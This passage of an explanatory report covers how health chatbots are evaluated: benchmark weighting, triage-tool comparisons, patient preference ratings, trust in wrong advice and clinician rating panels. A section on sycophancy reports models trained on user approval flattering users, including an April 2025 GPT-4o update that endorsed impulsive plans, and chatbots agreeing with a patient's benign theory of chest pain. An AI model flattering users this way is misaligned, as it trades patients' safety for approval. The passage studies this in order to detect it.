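Each criterion also belongs to one of five groups (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and following instructions), and each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The night-time service could look first at the scores for two themes, emergency referrals and asking for missing information, and give less attention to the total score.

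### Current scores and the weights behind them

A model's score can vary widely between versions of HealthBench, so a company could truthfully quote very different numbers as its result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full benchmark, 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. The older GPT-4o scored 88.7% on Consensus and 0.0% on Hard, but scores are cut off at zero, so a negative average would also appear as 0.0%.

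OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. The benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). It has 525 conversations and adjusts scores for length because long answers can sway automatic graders.

*InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 recent models in November 2026. It dropped the original HealthBench, which no longer separated models well, and kept HealthBench Professional. Of the ten highest-ranked models overall, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on HealthBench Professional in all six named specialties, from 56.5 out of 100 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 on safety and ethics, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, but still came sixth in the overall index,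 just behind two OpenAI models that scored about 60 or more on safety and ethics.

That index averages five benchmarks with equal weights. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each. Two of the benchmarks test reasoning and three test agency, meaning the ability to carry out tasks such as updating a medical record, so reasoning makes up 40% of the total. Based on the published scores for the two abilities, Opus 5.5 would lead if reasoning made up 60%, and GPT-6 Astra would lead if it made up 75%. Help for patients has in effect no weight, because none of the five benchmarks mainly tests it.

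Other indexes set their weights differently. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* weights abilities by how often they appear in healthcare jobs. This is reasonable for judging everyday usefulness, but it gives little weight to abilities that are rarely needed but save lives, such as spotting a brain bleed. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks themselves, derives its weights from the data. A measure gets more weight if its scores vary widely and overlap little with those on other measures. The resulting weights were nearly equal, at 33%, 36% and 32%. Although nobody had to pick these numbers, letting variation determine importance was still a human decision. If every chatbot missed emergencies equally often, this method would give those failures almost no weight.

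### Two triage tools compared

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools that help people at home decide where to seek care. Its evaluation framework, SAFE-Triage, combines human ratings, automatic measures, an AI grader and stress tests. In the LLM tool, GPT-5.2 questions the patient and rates the urgency. In the hybrid tool, the patient answers yes-or-no questions, a statistical model rates the urgency from the patient's age, sex, medical history and symptoms, and an LLM writes the text.

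The researchers took their cases from an anonymised database of emergency department visits. For 10,030 visits, they compared each tool's urgency rating with the triage nurse's, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They also turned 40 visits into vignettes, had a language model play the patient, and asked two critical care doctors to rate each tool's output from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities. To measure stability, they ran each vignette 20 times and recorded how often the tool gave its most common rating.

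| Measure | LLM tool | Hybrid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same urgency as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Stability | 85% | 100% |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 72.9 | 87.0 |
| Length in words | 230 | 125 |
| Doctors' average rating, out of 6 | 5.75 | 4.63 |

The hybrid tool was perfectly stable because its statistical model always gives the same output for the same input. In the large sample, that output differed from the nurse's rating more than half the time.

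The researchers also tested 12 cases of stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The LLM tool named the right condition in 69% of its runs, compared with 45% for the hybrid tool. But the hybrid tool's usual urgency rating matched the nurse's in 8 of the 12 cases, while the LLM tool's matched in 6. Twelve cases are too few to tell which tool is safer in such emergencies, but they show that a tool can be better at naming a condition and worse at judging its urgency.

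The doctors preferred the LLM tool on all 13 qualities. Two postgraduate students without medical training preferred it on all six qualities they rated, which concerned the conversation with the patient. But the doctors and the students barely agreed about which individual outputs were better, with a correlation between their scores of 0.13 for the LLM tool and −0.12 for the hybrid tool. One reason may be that the doctors gave the LLM tool nearly full marks for everything, with an average of 5.98 out of 6 for clarity, which left little variation to compare. The doctors also rated trust in the hybrid tool almost a point higher than the students did. Two healthy students can't represent emergency patients, but the result is a good reason not to use doctors' ratings in place of patients' own.

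The Flesch formula was no better as a substitute. It uses only sentence and word length, and its scores were better for the hybrid tool's text, but both the doctors and the students found the LLM tool clearer. Across individual outputs, the formula's scores had almost no correlation with the doctors' ratings of clarity (−0.006). A short question can be easy to read and still confuse a patient who can't see why the chatbot is asking it.

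Readable text can also be less safe. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (Saha, Churchill and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small, older models. The medical models wrote simpler text than the general ones but scored lower on safety and empathy. A service that weighted readability heavily could choose simple text that misleads people.

Some features of the SAFE-Triage study favoured the hybrid tool and others the LLM tool. The researchers tested the hybrid tool's statistical model on the same 10,030 visits they had used to fit it. When they held some visits back, the model matched the nurse only 39.6% of the time. But the doctors knew which tool they were rating. In the vignettes, the simulated patient also answered "no" when the hybrid tool asked about a symptom missing from the record, but could tell the LLM tool it didn't know. The LLM tool's lead on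 accuracy and undertriage is therefore more convincing than its lead in the ratings. Even those two measures are limited, because the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs, so some disagreements with the nurse may have been reasonable given the information the tools had.

### How the weights can reverse the result

Heerschap and colleagues don't calculate an overall score. The following illustrative example calculates one by putting four of their measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

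| | LLM tool | Hybrid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.575 | 0.428 |
| One minus undertriage | 0.869 | 0.702 |
| Stability | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Readability (Flesch score divided by 100) | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| **Average with stability counted twice** | 0.775 | 0.800 |

With equal weights, the LLM tool wins narrowly. The hybrid tool wins if stability counts double, or even if it counts only about 15% more than each of the other measures. The result therefore depends on whether stability gets a weight of 1.1 or 1.2, and it would be hard to defend choosing 1.1 over 1.2.

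An evaluator could change which tool wins without changing the weights. A case of undertriage lowers both of the first two measures, so an evaluator could reasonably remove exact accuracy to avoid counting the same mistake twice. The hybrid tool would then win by 0.857 to 0.816. If the tools were instead compared by a win rate like HELM's, they would tie, because each does better on two of the four measures.

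Now suppose the service rejects any tool that undertriages more than 15% of patients. The LLM tool passes with 13.1%, and the hybrid tool fails with 29.8%. The hybrid tool is ruled out however stable or readable it is, so the weights no longer affect the choice.

Like the weights, the 15% limit is a value judgement. The people affected should agree on the weights and limits before anyone runs the tests, because a supplier who already knows the results can easily find a plausible reason to give stability a weight of 1.2.

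### Four ways to report the results

| Rule | Which triage tool it selects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Either, depending on the weights | Stability can make up for missed emergencies |
| At most 15% undertriage overall | The LLM tool | Treats 14.9% as acceptable and 15.1% as a failure |
| At most 15% undertriage in every subgroup | Neither | Results for small groups are uncertain |
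| A profile with no total | Left to the reader | Readers may apply their own weights without noticing |

Undertriage rates differ widely between subgroups. Among 551 patients with acute neurological complaints, such as possible strokes, the LLM tool undertriaged 26.3% and the hybrid tool 58.3%. The LLM tool still passes overall because these patients made up only about 5% of the sample. Among 627 patients with injuries, it undertriaged 14.2%, with a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so its true rate might be above 15%. A service that sets a limit therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the top of its margin of error.

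Undertriage was highest among patients whom nurses had rated most urgent, at 67.1% for the LLM tool and 85.1% for the hybrid tool. These rates are high partly because no rating is more urgent, so any mistake counts as undertriage. The size of the mistakes is more informative. When the LLM tool was wrong, it was almost always off by one level, while the hybrid tool put 45.1% of these patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. A good report would show both the number and size of errors.

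If both tools fail, the service could still use the LLM tool for some patients and send everyone with neurological symptoms directly to a nurse. This option isn't visible from the total of 0.756, which combines neurological cases with all the others.

The service could also meet a limit on undertriage alone by sending everyone to hospital, so it needs a second limit, on overtriage. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with physicians and reported the two errors separately. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The SAFE-Triage data can't show whether its two tools would do the same with healthier people, because all the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital and only 43 of the 10,030 were in the two least urgent categories.

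A profile sometimes makes a total unnecessary. The doctors rated the LLM tool higher than the hybrid tool on every quality, so it would come first under any weighting of their average scores. *InclusionMed* compares scores with costs to find similar cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same overall score, but Fable costs $4.12 per task and Opus $1.68. A hospital that cares only about overall score and price has no reason to choose Fable, but one that mainly needs agency might, because Fable scores slightly higher on it.

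For a purchase like the night-time chatbot, the service can combine these rules. It can first reject every tool that fails a minimum standard, overall or in an important subgroup, then compare the profiles of the remaining tools. It needs a weighted sum only if the choice is still unclear, and should then report how far the weights would have to change to reverse the order.

### Average and worst-case performance

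Even a single metric can hide a trade-off, because an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. For example, two chatbots could each answer 90% of questions correctly but make their errors on different kinds of questions.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always right on 90 of 100 questions, always wrong on the other 10 | A 90% chance of being right on every question |
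| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all four tries | 90% | 66% |
| Right by majority vote of three tries | 90% | 97% |

Chatbot B looks less reliable, and for someone who asks only once and gets the wrong advice, it is no better than A. But its developer can run it three times and use the majority answer, which corrects most of its mistakes. Repetition doesn't help with Chatbot A, because it gives the same wrong answer each time, but evaluators can find the ten questions it gets wrong and send them to a person. Stability is therefore most useful when evaluators report it together with accuracy.

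Real models show a mixture of these patterns, which is why the best models' scores in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from about 97% on single tries to 86% when they had to be right every time. Health advice needs a similar test, because patients describe the same problem in different ways. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the five models on the original cases, at 91.7%, but lost about 10 percentage points on the rewritten ones. Google's MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases and lost at most 3.6 points under any kind of rewriting.

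Some of these rewrites may have changed the medical content as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across the tone and gender changes, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost an average of 14.2.

Evaluators can often report worst-case performance without running more tests. According to TechRound, HealthBench's developers plotted how scores fall when only the worst of several answers to each question counts. *InclusionMed* ran each HealthBench Professional conversation eight times but reported the average. Evaluators could use the same 4,200 graded answers per model to report how bad the worst of the eight tends to be.

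A similar problem arises within a single task when every step matters. PhysicianBench, another benchmark in the *InclusionMed* index, tests AI agents on 100 cases involving electronic health records, with 670 checkpoints in total. It counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. The ten leading models failed about 14% of the checkpoints. If those failures had fallen at random, only about 38% of the cases would have counted as successes. This all-or-nothing rule is right when one wrong order can harm a patient, but it is too strict for a draft that a doctor will correct anyway.

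### Do many metrics invite cherry-picking?

An evaluator who measures many things can choose which results to publicise. A company selling the hybrid tool could truthfully advertise it as perfectly consistent, brief and easier to read. Favourable results can also arise by chance. If two equally good tools are compared on 20 independent metrics, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

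A single metric doesn't solve this, because the company can still choose which one. It also gives buyers less information to check the claim. If the company had published only a readability score, nobody would have known about the undertriage.

A better safeguard is to write down the plan before testing begins. McKinney and colleagues recommend specifying the outcomes, any pass marks and the subgroups in a protocol, and correcting for the number of comparisons. The plan can name one main outcome, such as undertriage, and commit the evaluators to publishing all the others, including unfavourable ones. *InclusionMed* suggests testing an index afterwards by varying its weights and leaving out one benchmark at a time. The LLM tool's illustrative win over the hybrid tool fails this test because removing exact accuracy reverses the result, but its lower rate of undertriage doesn't depend on any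 weights.

A plan made in advance can also miss something important. Heerschap and colleagues found the high rate of undertriage for neurological complaints in an analysis they hadn't planned. They were right to publish it and to label it as exploratory. A service can now include neurological complaints in its own plan and set a limit on undertriage for them before it tests the next tool.

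## Asking users what they prefer, and where their ratings mislead

Suppose two night-time chatbots stay within the health service's limits on undertriage and overtriage, and the service wants the one that patients find clearer and easier to use. It has to ask patients, because in the comparison of triage tools, neither doctors' ratings nor a readability formula could replace patients' own opinions. Patients are the best judges of some things the service wants to know but poor judges of others, and their answers also depend on how it asks.

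### Ways of asking

In a paired vote, people see two answers without knowing which system wrote which, and pick the better one. Voting is quick, and it doesn't matter whether someone is a generous or a harsh marker. But a vote between two bad answers looks the same as a vote between two good ones, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people rated chatbots' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A slider captures more than a simple choice between answers because it shows how strongly people feel, but it takes more thought, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favourite answer did on qualities such as factuality. These ratings were only weakly related to how important the same people had earlier called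 each quality, perhaps partly because of how the study set the task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that people will choose according to what they said in advance they wanted.

Researchers can use questionnaires to measure people's experience of using a system. The best-known one for usability is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986. People rate how much they agree with ten statements, such as that the system was unnecessarily complex, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. The score can show that patients struggled to use a health chatbot, but not whether the chatbot's advice was right.

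In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) measure trust with five statements about trust and five about distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." They tested the scale on 385 people in the UK, who read a patient's case, chose where to seek care, read an AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, the trust score had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to what the AI recommended, compared with 0.24 for a widely used general questionnaire about trust in automation. A correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation in who switched, so a trust questionnaire can't replace watching what people do.

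These methods usually record an impression within minutes. In a diary study, patients spend several weeks noting each time they use the chatbot, what they did next and what they now think of the advice. An interviewer can then ask them why. People forget entries or drop out, and reading the diaries takes time, so these studies are usually small. But a diary could have revealed the problem with the antihistamine in the earlier example, because the widow might have rated that reply differently after a week of waking up confused.

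### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards usually turn paired votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each system gets a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a rival system in place of an exam question. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the difference between their scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If B also wins 60% of its votes against C, A's score is 0.81 higher than C's, so A should win 69% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Leaderboards can therefore rank dozens of systems without collecting many votes on every pair.

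The model gives each system a single score, and no set of such scores can reproduce circular preferences. Suppose most people prefer A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more thorough, and C to A because C is kinder. If the three majorities are equally large, the model gives all three systems the same score, although people have a clear preference in every pair.

Voters may also call a tie. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses a version of the model in which the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η. Here η is A's advantage and ν reflects how readily people call ties on the quality being judged. When two systems are evenly matched, the chance of a tie is ν/(ν + 2).

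### What pooling hides

A single ranking can hide a disagreement between groups, for example, when a large group mildly prefers A and a small group strongly prefers B.

| | Share of users | Votes for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Smaller group | 20% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 100% | 52% | 0.08 |

A wins overall with 52% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%). The pooled lead of 0.08 makes the two systems look almost interchangeable, although the larger group mostly prefers A and the smaller group mostly prefers B. The winner also depends on who takes part, because B would win if the smaller group made up more than 25% of the voters. If the service gave each group its favourite, 64% of votes would be for the system the voter received, instead of 52%.

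To find such disagreements, researchers have to record who is voting. PRISM did this in late 2023 with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. The models are long out of date, but the results still show how much a ranking depends on the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. When Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of 100 people, the order of the top ten models was very uncertain. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

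Petrova and colleagues describe HUMAINE, a larger and more recent project. It comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and so has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Its 23,404 participants in the UK and the US chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety, then picked an overall winner. The analysis weights the votes to match census data.

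Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models. Newer models have since replaced it, so the differences between groups are now more useful than the ranking. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the US, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among 18- to 34-year-olds but fifth among people aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these shifts are noise, because the votes barely separate many of the lower-ranked models. But noise should affect all three comparisons, so age probably matters most, and a health service with mostly older callers should not choose its chatbot by younger people's votes.

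Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they picked an overall winner. They could usually say which model was better, but often couldn't tell which was safer. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, but most everyday questions don't give a model the chance to do something dangerous. A researcher at Prolific makes this point in TechRadar's *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health* and calls for tests built around high-stakes situations. For example, asking two chatbots about a fitness plan doesn't show a user which one would miss a brain bleed.

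The HUMAINE leaderboard has grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). The paper proposes combining votes into a lottery instead of a ranking, so that each model gets a probability of being chosen. A lottery reflects disagreement better than a single winner, but a health service that can buy only one chatbot still has to decide whose preferences come first.

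### Warmer answers

Patients often prefer what AI systems write to what doctors write. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, most of which compared AI-written replies with those of physicians or other professionals. They estimated that AI replies were rated 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy on average (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time.

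That figure pools 2,604 ratings from only four of the ten studies, and the review gives two different lists of which four. The individual results also vary widely. Patients in a German study gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. But 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT just 1.38 points higher than physicians on a scale from 10 to 50, and were equally satisfied with both. A study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease found practically no difference (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), and ChatGPT did worse in that study in excerpts from longer consultations.

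The comparison often put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the best-known study, their replies came from an online forum and averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. Clinicians, not patients, rated the replies. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and the search ended in March 2025. There is good evidence that AI can write a single message that people find kind, but much weaker evidence that patients feel better understood over a course of treatment.

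In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (November 2026) accept the finding about empathy but argue that health systems still lack evidence on trust and safety, which matter most in deciding whether to use these tools widely. None of the studies measured trust directly. They recommend combining trust questionnaires with behavioural signs of trust, such as whether patients look for confirmation elsewhere or follow the plan. They consider the size of the empathy effect less important than the review's report that patients in the German study could not spot potentially harmful answers.

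### Trust in wrong advice

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing whether ChatGPT or the doctors on a medical website had written them. Three specialists in each field rated the same answers, and 16 of ChatGPT's answers struck at least one specialist as potentially harmful. The specialists gave these answers 3.93 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, while the patients rated both groups of answers about equally. Spotting a problem could take specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

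For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw a danger, so they often disagreed with each other too. ChatGPT also gave potentially harmful advice less often than the website's doctors, and the specialists rated its answers more correct (4.51 against 3.55). So the patients preferred the better source, but their ratings did not identify its most worrying answers. A service could use average ratings to choose a good chatbot without learning which of its answers could be dangerous.

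Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They sorted answers from GPT-3, an early model, by how accurate four physicians thought they were. In one experiment, 96 people without medical training rated how trustworthy these answers and doctors' answers were, without being told the source. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85 out of 5, accurate AI answers 4.26 and inaccurate AI answers 4.06. The difference between inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers was not statistically significant, and participants said they would be about as likely to follow either. Some "inaccurate" answers were only doubtful, because an answer could get that label if most of the physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate.

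People can spot some wrong advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chats, five of which contained wrong advice. Participants trusted the wrong advice about two points less than the other advice on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% of them judged each piece of wrong advice to be accurate. The most convincing piece attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The researchers decided which advice was wrong without a clinician, and they showed everyone the chats in the same order.

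People who depend more on AI may be less likely to notice its errors. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave people a hospital's discharge instructions alongside an AI version. For a random half, the AI version contained altered medical details. In the larger experiment, with 563 people and six alterations per text, participants of average dependency on AI trusted the correct version only 0.2 points more than the altered one on a five-point scale. In the researchers' regression, the difference falls to zero less than half a point above the average on the dependency scale. Putting the key passages in bold did not help. But dependency was self-reported, not randomly assigned, so the experiment can't show that using AI makes people less critical.

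Ratings in experiments may also overstate how readily people would follow advice about their own health. In a survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they had followed the advice, and only 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than those for search engines or health websites.

A high score on a health service's trust questionnaire is good only if the advice deserves that trust. Ideally, users would trust a chatbot's correct answers and be suspicious of its wrong ones. To check this, the service could run a test with invented cases, include some answers it knows to be wrong, and report trust in correct and wrong answers separately.

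### How approval produces flattery

Ratings become more dangerous when developers train models on them. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which people favoured answers that matched their own position and were less sensitive to errors, and other research in which an assertive tone distorted people's judgements. A model trained to win approval can therefore learn to agree with users and sound certain. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the likely cause in the training data, where human raters were more likely, all else being equal, to choose an answer that matched the user's views.

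In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this reward weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. None of the tests that decided the launch specifically measured sycophancy.

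The problem extends beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives, a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

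In health care, the person most at risk may be someone with chest pain who tells a chatbot that it is surely just indigestion. They will probably give a chatbot that agrees a better rating at the time than one that sends them to hospital. An evaluator can test for this kind of agreement by presenting the same symptoms with and without the patient's theory, and checking whether the chatbot recommends less urgent care when the theory is included. Users can't make this comparison because each of them sees only one of the two answers.

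### What experts miss, and what to ask whom

Leaving the judgement to experts would create other problems. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated AI answers and doctors' answers about equally accurate when they didn't know the source, but physicians who did know it rated the AI answers lower. The two panels had different members, which may explain part of the gap. Experts can also defer to AI too much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them.

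Experts and users also notice different things. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, 84% of health professionals but only 49% of young people reported problems with the answers they read, some written by ChatGPT and some by professionals. The professionals may have caught mistakes that the young people missed, or objected to things that don't matter to a teenager. These percentages don't show which. Experts also don't always write text that users find useful. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than what institutions had published. Their comments were mostly about clarity, and some found the official pages superficial.

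The earlier division of work between users and experts still makes sense, and for the night-time chatbot it could look like this.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the advice clear? | Patients, with a check that they understood it |
| Does it treat people with respect? | Patients, with results for each group |
| Does it fit their lives, such as having no car at night? | Patients, in interviews and diaries |
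| Is it correct? | Clinicians who don't know which system wrote it |
| Does it catch rare emergencies? | Test cases designed for the purpose |
| Are people healthier months later? | Measured health outcomes |

Patients are the final judges of whether an answer is respectful, because one that humiliates them has failed whatever a clinician thinks of its tone. Their ratings of clarity are less reliable, since people can think they have understood something when they haven't. One study in the review by Richter and colleagues measured understanding as well as opinions, and found that patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10 when GPT-4 simplified pathology reports. The health service can also test understanding by asking patients, straight after they read the chatbot's advice, what they would do next and how soon. If a patient rates the advice as perfectly clear but then explains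 that "urgent care" means ringing the GP in the morning, the service should rewrite it.

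## Getting human ratings that a second panel would reproduce

Suppose six clinicians rate the night-time chatbot's advice and mark 95% of its answers as safe. If another six would have marked only 80% of the same answers as safe, the first result depends heavily on which clinicians were chosen. Few evaluators can afford a second panel for every test, but they can set up the first so that a second would probably agree with it, and estimate how closely the two would agree.

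### How health researchers collect ratings now

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated LLMs' answers. The qualities they rated fall under six headings: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Panels had five or fewer members in 47 studies, and 22 of those had only one or two. Only nine studies combined clinicians with others, such as patients, carers or students. Some studies asked clinicians to rate empathy or how easily patients would understand an answer, which patients can judge better.

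The studies also used the same words for different things. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some, completeness in others and clarity in others, and five studies didn't define their criteria. Rating scales had between 3 and 12 points, and about a third of the studies used a rubric the researchers had written themselves. Only 12 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm.

Comparing a chatbot that scored 4.2 out of 5 in one study with one that scored 80% in another is therefore risky. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, converted results from many studies to a scale from 0 to 1. Median accuracy was 0.85 in studies that used rating scales and 0.72 in those that reported percentages. The studies tested different systems on different questions, so the type of scale may not explain the whole gap. The converted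 score also depends on the method, since 4 out of 5 becomes 0.80 if the researcher divides by five, but 0.75 if the lowest mark, 1, counts as zero. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the same people rated both systems.

Most organisations that already use health AI rely on fragmented evaluation methods that nobody can repeat, according to Endless Health and The Agency Fund. The two groups are giving ten such organisations $20,000 each to develop benchmarks and publish their methods.

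### How to run a rating panel

A rater who has to decide whether an answer is "clear" or "safe" must first define the word, and two raters will define it differently. A better criterion is based on something the rater can point to in the answer, and comes with an example for each mark. For the night-time chatbot, one criterion could be whether the patient learns where to go and how soon.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
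|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gives both the place and the time | "Go to the emergency department now." |
| 1 | Gives only one of them | "You need to see someone tonight." |
| 0 | Gives neither, or leaves the patient to work it out | "Keep an eye on it and get help if you are worried." |

Borderline examples are the most useful because raters differ on them. For *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of physicians graded the same 5,750 answers, which directly tests whether a second panel reproduces the first panel's ratings. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult answers were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. The last row of the table settles these cases in advance by giving no credit for advice the patient has to infer.

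The next step is to choose raters for what they can judge, following the earlier division of work between clinicians and patients. The patients should resemble the people who will use the chatbot, because a panel of graduates may find an answer readable when many users would not. If the results have to hold beyond one hospital, the clinicians should come from more than one.

Raters then need practice. They can each mark about ten answers alone, then compare their marks and discuss the differences, while the evaluator rewrites any criterion that confused them. These practice answers should not count towards the results. After that, raters should work independently, because a panel that discusses every answer may adopt the view of its most senior member.

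Raters also shouldn't know which system wrote each answer. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that only 41 reported blinding their raters. Blinding can also fail. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT's advice on medicines with physicians' advice, all three raters could reliably tell which answers came from the AI, and as co-authors of the study they had a stake in the result. Evaluators can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each answer and reporting how often they were right.

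In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five experts rated answers stripped of the models' characteristic opening and closing phrases and their reference lists. Removing these clues made the models harder to recognise, but the experts could no longer judge the references, and they read something slightly different from what a user would see.

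Each rater should get the answers in a different random order, with the systems mixed together. Otherwise one system's answers may always come last, when raters are tired or have become stricter. Including a few answers twice shows whether raters give the same answer the same rating each time.

Finally, the evaluator should decide how to settle disagreements before the rating starts. Ratings of clarity can be averaged, but deciding safety by majority vote can be dangerous. In the study by Armbruster and colleagues, a majority vote would have cleared 15 of the 16 answers that at least one specialist considered potentially harmful. A more cautious rule is to send every flagged answer to another clinician, who reads the objection and decides. The evaluator should still keep the original ratings, because agreement reached after discussion is not evidence that a second panel would have agreed.

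### QUEST and later standards

Tam and colleagues used their review to develop a framework called QUEST. The letters stand for five things to evaluate: the quality of the information, the system's understanding and reasoning, its style of expression, the safety of its answers, and people's trust in it. These cover 17 more specific dimensions, such as accuracy, empathy and bias, and evaluators choose the ones that suit the task.

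The work has three phases. Evaluators first set out the system's goals and tasks, the people it affects and what would count as success. Raters then mark the answers, and the evaluators measure how well the marks agree. If agreement is poor, a panel of experts revises the guidelines, the raters retrain and the process repeats until agreement reaches a target, such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. In the last phase, the evaluators calculate a mean or median for each dimension and compare it with automatic measures.

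For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 answers and six raters. For uses such as medical education, they suggest 100 answers and four raters. They based the numbers of answers on the upper end of the range used in earlier studies rather than calculating how many a reliable result requires.

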